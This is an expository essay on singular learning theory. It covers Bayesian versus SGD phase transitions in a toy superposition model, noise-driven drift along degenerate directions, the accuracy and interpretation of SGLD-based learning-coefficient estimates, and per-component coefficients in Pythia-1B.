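In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the free energy formula on a network small enough to analyse by hand. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network is trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct all six. In each example, only one of the six inputs is nonzero, and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The weights assign each input a vector in the plane, and each output has a bias.

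Chen and colleagues found many critical points, settings where the gradient of the loss is zero, in which the arrows form regular polygons. They calculated λ exactly for three of these critical points.

| Solution | Output for the sixth input | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | Always 0 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | Always 1/12, its average value | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | A reconstruction | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

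Here λ is half the number of constrained directions. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, and rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so the 6-gon has 17 constrained directions and λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move a little without any effect, which leaves 14 constrained directions and λ = 7.

The 6-gon has a lower loss and a higher λ, so the posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as n grows. Predicting the n at which this happens requires the right scale for the loss. The losses in the table are squared errors summed over the six outputs. Ignoring the sixth input adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss, which accounts for most of the 5-gon's total. Chen and colleagues state a probability model with a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so its free energy should use half the difference between the losses in the table, but their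 calculation uses the full difference.

| Difference in loss | Crossover from L and λ alone | Crossover with the paper's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02055, as in the table | n ≈ 445 | n ≈ 601 |
| 0.01028, with the factor of ½ | n ≈ 1,010 | n ≈ 1,316 |

The constant terms, which Chen and colleagues take from the prior alone, penalise the 6-gon for its longer arrows. This adds 2.75 to the difference in free energy and raises the crossover by about a third. Chen and colleagues say the constant terms are not well understood, and other contributions to them could move the crossover either way. Each further unit of difference in free energy shifts the crossover by roughly 55 examples on the first scale and 110 on the second.

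To find where the switch happens, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each value of n and sorted them by shape. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. This closely matches their prediction of 601 if the sampler also left out the factor of ½. If it used the model as stated, the prediction should have been about 1,316, and the missing constants would have to total about −6, twice the size of the ones included. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior switches from the simpler solution to the better-fitting one at a moderate n, but weaker evidence that the formula can predict where the switch happens.

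### Transitions with more data and transitions during training

Chen and colleagues call the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon a Bayesian transition. It appears when one compares posteriors for different numbers of examples. A dynamical transition happens within a single training run, when SGD moves from a plateau near one critical point to a plateau near another.

They looked for dynamical transitions by training on 1,000 examples, starting close to a 4-gon. In the runs that had transitions, the loss fell in steps and the estimated λ rose at each step. They also started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, which also settled on plateaus at the known critical points. Neubauer and Assis report reproducing the paper's results before extending the experiments to inputs with more nonzero values.

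The same critical points matter for both SGD and the posterior, but the transitions between them can differ. Chen and colleagues saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon but never from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Those runs used n = 1,000 training examples, and at that size the 6-gon had already overtaken the 5-gon in the sampled posterior. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon but a higher loss. On the paper's loss scale, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon only near n = 1,600, long after the 6-gon does. By these estimates, some SGD runs therefore reached a solution that does not have the largest share of the posterior at any n. Chen and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian transition may have no dynamical counterpart when the two regions are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, though SGD might still make the move with a low probability at each step.

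Chen and colleagues instead propose a link from SGD transitions to Bayesian ones. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, there is some n at which the second solution's free energy drops below the first's. Neither solution needs to have the largest share of the posterior, so the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon qualifies. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all the observed transitions except two between variants of the 4-gon, for which it was inconclusive. This test is fairly easy to pass, because SGD transitions lower the loss and, if the constants are ignored, any such transition that also raises λ has a Bayesian antecedent. For the 4-gons, they also had to rely on estimates of λ, which came out negative for some of the most degenerate ones.

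### What the theorem covers

Watanabe's theorem describes the posterior a Bayesian learner holds after taking all n examples into account, in the limit of large n. Increasing n adds data, whereas a training run usually takes many steps on the same data, so the sequence of posteriors as n grows does not describe how training proceeds.

The theorem does not predict the order in which training visits solutions, or whether it reaches the favoured one. The posterior weight of a region is an integral over the parameter settings inside it, so it is the same whether the region lies next to the starting point or on the far side of a high barrier, whereas SGD has to reach the region in small steps.

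Some recent work applies the theory during training by using a separate Bayesian model for the neighbourhood of each point on the training path. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) presents this extension as a proposal from earlier research. The local models describe the loss landscape around the current parameters, but do not determine where the parameters will go next. Wang and Murfet likewise call it a hypothesis, rather than a theorem, that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours.

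Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to use free energy to predict the timing of transitions, by analogy with chemistry, where reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53 and studied the 168 that grokked, which means they memorised the training examples and only later generalised. The change in free energy had the expected relationship with the logarithm of the delay, but the fit was poor. In 60 runs of the superposition model, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. Chemical reaction rates depend on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them, and Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers in a network to future work.

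## What moves parameters along flat directions, and does SGD behave as the Bayesian theory says?

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters move downhill at a speed equal to the size of the loss gradient. Gradient flow leaves out the noise of real training, but it shows which changes to the parameters the loss alone can reverse.

### How fast the loss undoes a displacement

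Suppose something has pushed a single parameter a distance x₀ from its best value. If the loss is a parabola with curvature k, the gradient is kx and the displacement decays exponentially, as x₀·e^(−kt). It halves every 0.69/k units of time, however small it already is. If the loss rises as the fourth power, with gradient c·x³, the displacement follows

x(t) = x₀ / √(1 + 2c·x₀²·t).

The first halving now takes 3/(2c·x₀²), and each later halving takes four times as long as the one before. On a flat loss the parameter stays where it is. These are the times for a displacement that starts at 0.1:

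| Loss | Time to reach 0.05 | Time to reach 0.01 | Time to reach 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola, curvature 1 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Parabola, curvature 0.001 | 693 | 2,303 | 4,605 |
| Fourth power, c = 1 | 150 | 4,950 | 499,950 |
| Flat | never | never | never |

One unit of time is about 100 SGD steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so the first halving takes 69 steps on the steep parabola and 15,000 on the fourth-power loss. The second row shows a sloppy direction. It starts slower than the fourth-power direction but overtakes it, because the sloppy direction's half-life stays constant.

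The model that multiplies a and b, with a right answer of 0, follows the third row exactly when a and b start equal. With a right answer of 1, the slope at (1.1, 0.9) along the straight line back to (1, 1) was 0.002, but gradient flow does not follow that line. It changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, with the same constant, so a² − b² stays at its initial value of 0.4. The flow quickly restores the product to 1 and stops at about (1.104, 0.905), without returning to (1, 1).

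### Initialisation and weight decay

Under gradient flow, then, the starting point determines where on the curve ab = 1 the parameters end up. The same is true of the two-input model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ when x₁ always equals x₂ in training. Every gradient changes both weights equally, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both fit the training data perfectly, but for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the first predicts 0.5 and the second 1.5.

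Weight decay removes this dependence on the starting point, though slowly. A penalty of γ times the sum of squared weights pulls every weight towards zero at a rate of 2γ. With γ = 0.0001, w₁ − w₂ halves in about 3,500 units of time, or 350,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Weight decay also acts in steep directions, but the loss gradient is stronger there. On the fourth-power loss, the two are equally strong at a displacement of about 0.014, and weight decay is stronger below that.

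In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) works out the general case for noisy training near zero loss. Weight decay adds a drift along the set of perfect fits, equal to the component of the weight-decay force tangent to that set.

### Drift from gradient noise

SGD takes finite steps, and each batch gives a slightly different gradient. In the a·b model we can calculate the effect exactly. Let g be the derivative of one batch's loss with respect to the product ab. A step with learning rate η changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, so it turns a² − b² into

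(a² − b²)·(1 − η²g²).

The terms proportional to η cancel, which is why gradient flow conserves a² − b², but the η² term remains and, for small steps, always shrinks the difference. Suppose the label noise has variance 1, each batch holds one example and η is 0.01. On the curve ab = 1, g² then averages 1, so each step removes about one ten-thousandth of a² − b², and the difference takes about 6,900 steps to halve. By comparison, an error in the product ab near (1, 1) halves in about 35 steps. With batches of 32, g² is 32 times smaller on average, so a² − b² takes about 220,000 steps to halve.

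Noise therefore moves the parameters along the curve from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1). The loss and the learning coefficient λ are the same everywhere on the curve, so this drift selects among solutions that λ does not distinguish.

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version that covers the rescaling of ReLU neurons, the matrix products in attention, and weights whose overall scale a normalisation layer cancels. Each of these symmetries has a quantity like a² − b² that gradient flow conserves and SGD changes. Apart from special cases, each symmetry direction has exactly one resting point, where the noise pushing the quantity up balances the noise pushing it down. For normalised weights without weight decay, that point is at infinity, so the weights keep growing.

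When Ziyin and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks with SGD, the drift led to flatter solutions for some input distributions and sharper ones for others. In a matrix factorisation problem, SGD ended close to the predicted resting point, while noiseless gradient descent from the same start ended about ten times further away.

The theorem applies only if the loss on every example has the symmetry, so it covers function-preserving directions much better than data-dependent ones. In the two-input model, each example's gradient changes w₁ and w₂ equally, so gradient noise never changes w₁ − w₂. The drift also stops if the network fits every training example perfectly, because every batch gradient is then zero. Ziyin and colleagues consider that case irrelevant to large language models, which have far more training text than they could fit exactly. The main proof replaces SGD with a continuous-time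 equation, and convergence to the resting point requires further conditions on the noise.

### Collapse towards smaller networks

Gradient noise can also remove parts of a network. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) study invariant sets, which are regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it enters. For common activation functions, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are also zero, so the weights stay at zero. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In both cases the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

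SGD can be drawn towards such a set because the noise fades as the parameters approach it. Imagine that each step multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is 1.05, so on average the weight grows. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so over a long run the weight almost certainly shrinks to nothing. With one parameter θ and an invariant set at θ = 0, Chen, Kunin and colleagues prove that the set attracts SGD if

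L″(0) + ½·D″(0) > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss and D″ measures how fast the noise grows with distance from the set. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With enough noise the condition holds even where L″ is negative, so SGD can settle at a saddle point or a local maximum of the training loss.

A Bayesian learner would not do that, because with enough data lower loss outweighs any difference in λ. But a dead neuron is at the point where the two lines of minima of the a²b² loss cross, so noise moves parameters towards it and the posterior has more volume near it, for different reasons.

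The proof again uses a continuous-time approximation, which matches the mean and variance of SGD's steps. The attraction is local, so a run must come close to the set before it is drawn in. But Chen, Kunin and colleagues found vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks, as the theory predicts.

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

The most common objection to applying singular learning theory to neural networks is that its theorems describe Bayesian posteriors, while people train networks with SGD. A commenter on the forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* granted that SGD might well prefer broad basins, but saw no obvious mechanism that would draw it to the points where basins cross.

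In the best-known critique of the theory, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) holds that SGD is empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. Skalse objects instead that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. A function with a low λ need not be simple in any ordinary sense, so a bias towards low λ helps generalisation only if the architecture happens to give simple functions a low λ.

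Skalse illustrates this with a fourth-degree polynomial. Its constant term is one parameter, its x coefficient is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only training point is (1, 1), which both x² and x⁴ fit. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

The example does not work as stated. With one training point, λ is ½ at every solution, because changing the constant term always changes the output at the same rate. If the data instead determine all five coefficients, the rule for adding separate terms gives λ = 5/2 for both the constant function 1 and x⁴. Their multiplicities are 11 and 7, which slightly favours the constant. The general point still holds. Daniel Murfet agreed in the comments that such a model could exist, and Lau and colleagues' lookup-table model is one.

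Murfet replied that the theory came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, if someone could settle whether the large-n limit is appropriate, whether the variance condition holds, and how the posterior relates to SGD. But Murfet considered the results "far from resolving" why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and saw the theory's value instead in explaining phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed that it could be useful for this.

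Another commenter thought Skalse had missed the real weakness, and that the difference between SGD and sampling matters much more than many people realise. As evidence, the commenter noted that small networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their training examples even though a general solution exists. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior weight, so a sampler would sometimes find it too. Settling the disagreement would require comparing how often SGD memorises with the posterior weight of memorisation, and neither gave those numbers.

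Skalse also objected to the infinite-data limit, and Vaintrob makes a similar point in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. For any fixed network, the theory is exact once n is large enough, but at realistic n its errors could be exponentially large in the number of parameters. This would be a problem even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior.

### Noise of equal strength in every direction

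The Bayesian comparison is exact for one kind of noisy training, Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to gradient flow. If it runs for long enough, it visits each parameter setting in proportion to e^(−L/T), where the temperature T depends on the strength of the noise. At T = 1/n, this distribution is the posterior with a flat prior.

Larsson's paper supplies the mechanism that the forum commenter missed, at least for this noise. Consider the a²b² loss, with training starting on the valley floor at a = 3 and b = 0. Noise makes b jitter around zero, and whenever b is not zero, the loss slopes down towards the origin in the a direction. The slope is proportional to a·b², and the average b² is proportional to 1/a² because the valley widens towards the origin. The resulting drift in a is therefore proportional to −1/a. It gets stronger as a shrinks,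 and the parameters eventually reach the origin and stay there.

In Larsson's analysis of w₁²w₂⁴, a run that starts on the line w₁ = 0, where λ = ½, drifts to the point where the two lines cross. It then continues along the line w₂ = 0, where λ = ¼, and does not return. In general, the noise moves the parameters towards points with lower λ, or with higher multiplicity at equal λ. Larsson derives these motions separately for each part of the set of perfect fits. There is still no proof that real Langevin runs converge to them and that the parts join up.

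The pull toward singular points depends on the loss being analytic. Skalse describes a non-analytic two-parameter loss in which a random walk would rarely be near the most singular point. An analytic approximation would be flatter around that point, and this flatness creates the pull. ReLU networks do not have analytic losses, so it is an open question how much of Larsson's result carries over to them.

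Two solutions may also lie in separate valleys with a barrier of height h between them. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove that the average time Langevin dynamics takes to get out of a valley with coefficient λ is proportional to

T^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/T)^(m−1) · e^(h/T),

where d is the number of parameters. At T = 0.0001, lowering λ by ½ makes the wait 100 times longer. Raising the barrier by just 0.001 makes it 22,000 times longer. So λ matters, but small differences in barrier height matter more, and λ contains no information about barriers. The formula assumes that the lowest route out passes over a single ordinary saddle point, and Wang and Zhu do not extend it to the noise of real SGD.

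### Why SGD noise is different

SGD's noise comes from differences between training examples, so it is strong in directions that affect the loss on individual examples and weak in the others. Near a minimum of a model that matches the source of the data, the variance of a single example's gradient in any direction is close to the curvature h. The restoring force is also proportional to h, so the two effects cancel, and in the long run SGD with learning rate η and batch size B spreads out with variance η/(2B) in every direction. The posterior for n training examples has variance 1/(nh), which is larger in flatter directions. If the two distributions have the same width at a curvature of 1, the posterior is 100 times wider at a curvature of 0.0001.

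The tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* compares SGD's distribution with the Bayesian posterior on small models with 200 data points. It sets the learning rate η so that η/(2B) = 1/n, following a 2017 result by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei that treats SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler. SGD's distribution closely matches the posterior for a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, but this is an easy case because the two curvatures are 1 and 2.

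The second model is a mixture of two normal distributions, whose parameters are the second distribution's share and position. This model is singular. The standard quadratic approximation predicts that SGD's distribution is centred at the best fit, (0.485, 0.144). SGD's average was (0.308, 0.200), much closer to the posterior's average of (0.342, 0.238). The longest axis of SGD's distribution was also about 58 degrees away from the predicted axis.

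The tutorial reports that the predicted variances were ten times too large as well, but its formula leaves out the learning rate of 0.1. Including it gives predictions of 0.0004 and 0.0052, close to the measured 0.0005 and 0.0045. So the approximation gets the size of the cloud about right but its position and orientation wrong. SGD itself was a better rough guide to the posterior than the approximation people use to justify the comparison.

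### Where SGD gets stuck

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, looked for cases where SGD ends up at different parameters from those where the posterior concentrates. They used models with one or two parameters, whose output is the input multiplied by a polynomial in the parameters.

The one-parameter experiments used losses with two minima separated by a barrier. When one minimum was an ordinary parabola and the other was degenerate, SGD runs with a large enough learning rate left the parabola at a steady rate until nearly all of them were in the degenerate minimum, which the posterior also favours. When both minima were degenerate, to different degrees, no run that started in the less degenerate one left it, with or without momentum, although the posterior moved entirely to the more degenerate one as n grew.

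With two parameters, a valley of perfect fits led to a more degenerate point at the origin, with no barrier in the way. In one version, the loss rose as a parabola across the valley, and SGD zigzagged along the valley to the origin. In the other, the loss rose more slowly than a parabola, and each SGD run stopped where it first reached the valley, while the posterior concentrated at the origin.

The a·b model with a right answer of 0 shows why. At (3, 0), a batch's gradient is g(b, a) = (0, 3g), so noise pushes b away from zero, and the loss then pushes a towards zero. If the model's output is a²b²x instead, the gradient is g(2ab², 2a²b), which is zero at (3, 0) for every batch, so SGD stays there. Corlouer and Macé show that for all models of their type, the noise near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian, so to leading order it vanishes along every degenerate direction.

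Even where SGD does reach the origin, its drift weakens as a shrinks, whereas under Langevin dynamics the drift grows as 1/a. The earlier factor of 1 − η²g² applies here too, so with the same noise variance, learning rate and single-example batches as before, a halves about every 14,000 steps. Corlouer and Macé likewise saw their runs slow down a lot near the most degenerate point.

Corlouer and Macé say clearly that these are toy models. Real networks are not linear in their inputs, have many steep directions through which noise can enter, and usually stop training before they reach a minimum. But a model with two parameters is enough to show that SGD does not always go where the posterior concentrates, even when it could get there along a path on which the loss never increases.

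### Late training as diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to correct the Bayesian picture to account for which parameter settings SGD can reach. They treat late training like water seeping through soil, with the low-loss settings as the pores.

A particle in open space wanders a distance proportional to √t. Networks under SGD tend to move faster than this early in training and slower later. In a porous medium, the distance grows as t^(1/w), where w is more than 2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take over a relation from physics, w = 2λ/s, in which λ describes the volume of the pores. The other quantity, s, is the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly the particle fills the volume it can reach. They then choose a length scale ξ over which to average out small irregularities, which gives a diffusion coefficient

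D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s).

If D is roughly constant in a region and SGD reaches a steady state there, the chance of finding SGD at a given parameter setting is proportional to e^(−L/D). With m training examples and a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to e^(−mL). SGD's distribution is therefore the posterior raised to the power 1/(mD), which statisticians call a tempered posterior. Because D depends on λ and s, the amount of tempering varies by region, which is how the theory accounts for accessibility.

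The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, a λ that is constant within each region, and a steady state, which the abstract of the 2026 conference version qualifies with "if it exists". The weakest step is replacing SGD's noise, which differs by direction, with the single number D. Hennick and De Baerdemacker prove that the error from this replacement shrinks toward zero as the learning rate falls or the batch size grows. But the noise shrinks at the same rate, so the error need not become small relative to the noise. Corlouer and Macé found no noise at all along a degenerate direction, where a theory with a single D still assumes some.

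The direction of the correction also depends on ξ. A higher λ lowers D if ξ is above 1, as the paper's discussion says, but raises it if ξ is below 1, as in the main test, which used ξ = 0.5.

For that test, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of the posterior. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior. After tempering, the two distributions agreed almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.009. However, they chose the value of ξ that made theory and data agree best, and they started the posterior sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ. The result shows that adjusting one number can make the two distributions agree near solutions that SGD has already found, but it is little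 evidence about solutions that SGD never finds.

They also measured how far the weights moved in image classifiers and small language models. A power law fitted most of the runs very well, with r² around 0.98 for the language models. This supports slow diffusion but not the role of λ in it, because they calculated s from the fitted exponent and λ, so any power law would have produced some value of s. Their prediction that s never exceeds λ means only that the exponent is at most ½. In 50 runs of one network on handwritten digits, s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5 while λ stayed between 18 and 24, so s varies widely with the random start.

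The theory does not cover Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately and is the optimiser most people use for language models. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested both optimisers and found that the distance travelled correlated strongly with λ under SGD but not under Adam. For the smallest language model trained with Adam, s was 36.6, above the model's λ of 32. The researchers suggest that Adam in effect changes how distance is measured, so its landscape may have different singularities.

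They set early training aside, arguing that a steady state does not depend on how the run began. That argument applies only to runs long enough to reach a steady state, and they leave the time this takes to future work. In their own language-model runs, they trained finished models for another 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with a batch size of only 16. These runs lasted 0.01 in the time units of the first table, so the loss would halve a displacement only along directions with a curvature of about 70 or more.

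## How is the coefficient measured, and does it show which directions are constrained?

To estimate λ for an ordinary trained network, researchers shift its weights at random around the solution, favouring shifts that keep the loss low, and measure how much the loss rises on average.

### Turning a volume into an average

Near a solution w\*, the volume of settings with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, so the volume per unit of excess loss at ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). If we draw settings from this neighbourhood with probability proportional to e^(−τ·excess loss), where τ is large, their average excess loss is λ/τ. Multiplying that average by τ gives λ.

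This calculation is exact for a pure power law. When the multiplicity m is above 1, the logarithm in the volume law causes an error that shrinks very slowly as τ grows. For the a²b² loss on the square from −1 to 1, where λ is ½ and m is 2, the calculation gives 0.41 at τ = 10,000 and 0.44 at τ = 1,000,000.

Lau and colleagues build their estimator on the same principle. They draw settings from a modified posterior in which each setting w has weight

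e^(−nβ·L_n(w)) · e^(−(γ/2)·|w − w\*|²).

L_n is the average loss over the n training examples, as before, and nβ takes the place of τ. The second factor is a Gaussian that keeps the draws near w\*, and γ sets how tightly. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n over the draws − L_n(w\*)).

Lau and colleagues set β, the inverse temperature, to 1/log n, following a 2013 result of Watanabe's. With β = 1, as in ordinary Bayesian learning, the draws are so close to the minimum that chance differences between the training loss and the population loss are as large as the excess loss. Lowering β to 1/log n lets the draws spread to excess losses about log n times larger, where these differences matter less. The remaining random error is of order √(λ/(2·log n)), or about 6 for a λ of 1,000 and a million examples. With that many examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a λ of 1,000 corresponds to an average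 rise in loss of 0.014.

The estimate replaces the ball in the definition of the LLC with a Gaussian, which has no sharp edge. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate still converges to the LLC for suitable values of γ, but they have no proof.

### Drawing the samples

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the draws. It starts at w\* and repeatedly adds

(η/2) · [−nβ·g + γ·(w\* − w)] + noise,

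where η is the step size and g is the loss gradient on a random batch. The first term pulls the weights downhill, the second pulls them back towards w\*, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in every coordinate. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. On a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. The two gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

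Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most for accuracy. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high, or the numbers overflow. They recommend a γ of 1 to 10. A larger γ can outweigh the loss gradient, so that the draws reflect only the Gaussian. They also advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding the draws before that point.

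The length of the run also limits how far the draws spread. In a direction with almost no curvature, the sampler moves at random, and the variance of its position grows by η per step. In their largest experiments, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps with η = 0.00000002, so a weight could move about 0.03 at most. With γ = 1, the Gaussian alone would have allowed a spread of 1. A short run therefore misses part of the rise in loss in a shallow direction, but misses nothing in an exactly flat one, where the loss doesn't change.

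The estimate can also be negative, even though λ never is. Suppose training stopped at a distance of 0.1 from the bottom of a parabola with curvature 1, where the loss is 0.005 above its minimum. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the draws gather around the true minimum. The formula then subtracts about 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 from the correct value of ½, giving an estimate of −4.5. Real networks usually stop before reaching a minimum, so an estimate can reflect unfinished training as well as degeneracy.

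### Checks against known answers

Aoyagi's formula gives the exact λ of deep linear networks, so Lau and colleagues used these networks to test the estimator. They generated random networks in size classes from around 1,000 to around 100 million parameters, with about a hundred networks in most classes and 54 in the largest. The estimates were close to the formula's values over the whole range, and were equally accurate at exact solutions and at solutions that SGD had found.

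This is strong evidence that the method can work at scale, with some qualifications. The formula gives the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, but the estimate is for one randomly chosen solution, whose λ could be higher. Lau and colleagues also tuned the sampler separately for each size class, and their advice on tuning comes largely from these same networks. For a language model, the true λ is unknown, so the sampler can't be tuned to match it.

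Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed the first of these problems by using later results on the geometry of deep linear networks to generate individual solutions whose λ they knew exactly. Some were "special" points, the most degenerate solutions available, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate, in networks of at most about 10,000 parameters, because computing λ at a generic point requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems.

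They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt to the size of recent gradients, like the optimisers they are named after, and the other two use momentum. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs at those step sizes diverged. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run.

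Most users care less about the value of λ than about whether it is higher at one point than at another. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also counted how often the estimates ranked a pair of solutions correctly, and the adaptive samplers again did better. But the errors depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points and consistently too low at special ones, so they would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds. The adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at generic points.

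Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to impossible values, whereas AdamSGLD's get worse gradually. RMSPropSGLD had the same advantage over plain SGLD on attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but apparently wrong estimates without warning. Because the true λ of a transformer isn't known, they could compare only the stability of the estimates in that test, not their accuracy.

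No theory explains why SGLD works as well as it does. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow much faster. A step that starts far enough from the minimum overshoots it and lands further away than it started, and the next step overshoots by more.

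Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that λ in these networks always equals half the local codimension, which is roughly the number of directions leading away from the nearby perfect fits. The networks can have crossings like the one in a²b², but not a loss like w₁²w₂⁴, whose λ of ¼ is below half the codimension. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the estimator on a solution where this kind of flatness lowers λ.

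### What an estimate counts

The LLC is defined by a limit, but every estimate uses finite values of nβ and γ. For a quadratic loss we can work out what the estimate then measures. Along a direction where the loss is ½hx², the draws follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ). Their average excess loss is h/2 times that variance, and multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to λ̂:

½ · s/(1 + s), where s = nβh/γ.

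The estimate is the sum of these contributions. A direction with s = 100 adds 0.495, one with s = 1 adds 0.25, and one with s = 0.01 adds 0.005. The estimate is therefore 0.75, although all three directions are constrained and the true λ is 1.5.

The estimate is thus a soft count of constrained directions. Steep directions add almost ½ each, and shallow ones add almost nothing. If every s is large, the estimate is close to half the number of constrained directions, however steep they are. If every s is small, it is close to half the sum of the s values, so it measures total curvature rather than the number of directions. The formula is not specific to singular learning theory. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that it is half the "effective number of well-determined parameters" that David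 MacKay defined in 1992.

An earlier example, x² + 0.000001·y², had a true λ of 1 but behaved like a strip with λ = ½ at ordinary tolerances. With a million examples and γ = 1, y has an s of 0.14 and adds 0.06 to the estimate, bringing it to 0.56. With γ = 100, the estimate is 0.50. The estimate is arguably more useful than the exact limit for predicting how far a weight can move without increasing the loss much, but the estimator's settings partly determine which directions count as free.

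A single contribution is also ambiguous, because a loss of x⁴ and a parabola with s = 1 both add ¼. Repeating the estimate at a different temperature can distinguish them. If nβ is ten times larger, the parabola adds 0.45, while the x⁴ loss still adds about ¼.

Unlike λ, the soft count depends on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier model with ab = 1, λ is ½ everywhere, but with nβ and γ both set to 100, the soft count is 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.495 at (10, 0.1), where the curvature is greater. Lau and colleagues got the same estimate when they rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, but only after rescaling the sampler's steps by hand to match.

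### From the whole network to its parts

An estimate of the learning coefficient λ for a whole network combines all directions into one number, so it cannot show which of them are constrained. Lau and colleagues estimated λ at around 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million parameters trained on handwritten digits. If the data constrained every parameter, λ would be about 932,000. The network evidently has a great deal of freedom, but the estimate does not show in which directions.

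The usual way to locate degeneracy within a network is the weight-refined local learning coefficient (LLC), which George Wang, Hoogland and others introduced in 2025. The sampler moves only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest of the network fixed. In small models whose workings were already known, the estimates separated attention heads with different roles.

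The learning coefficients for separate parts of a model don't always add up to the coefficient for the whole. If the loss is (u + v)², λ is ½ when only u varies, ½ when only v varies, and still ½ when both vary. The loss constrains only the sum u + v, so adding the separate coefficients counts that constraint twice.

The opposite can happen when one part backs up another. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is a + b − ab, at a = b = 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, so each one looks completely unconstrained by itself. Setting both to zero changes the output to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², so the pair has λ = ½ although each parameter alone has λ = 0. A change to one component that has no effect on the output can therefore begin to affect it once another component changes.

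### A test in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues compared geometry with function in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the two main building blocks of a transformer.

The task was to close nested brackets of four types in the right order. At the end of training, Pythia-1B chose the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal continuations. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

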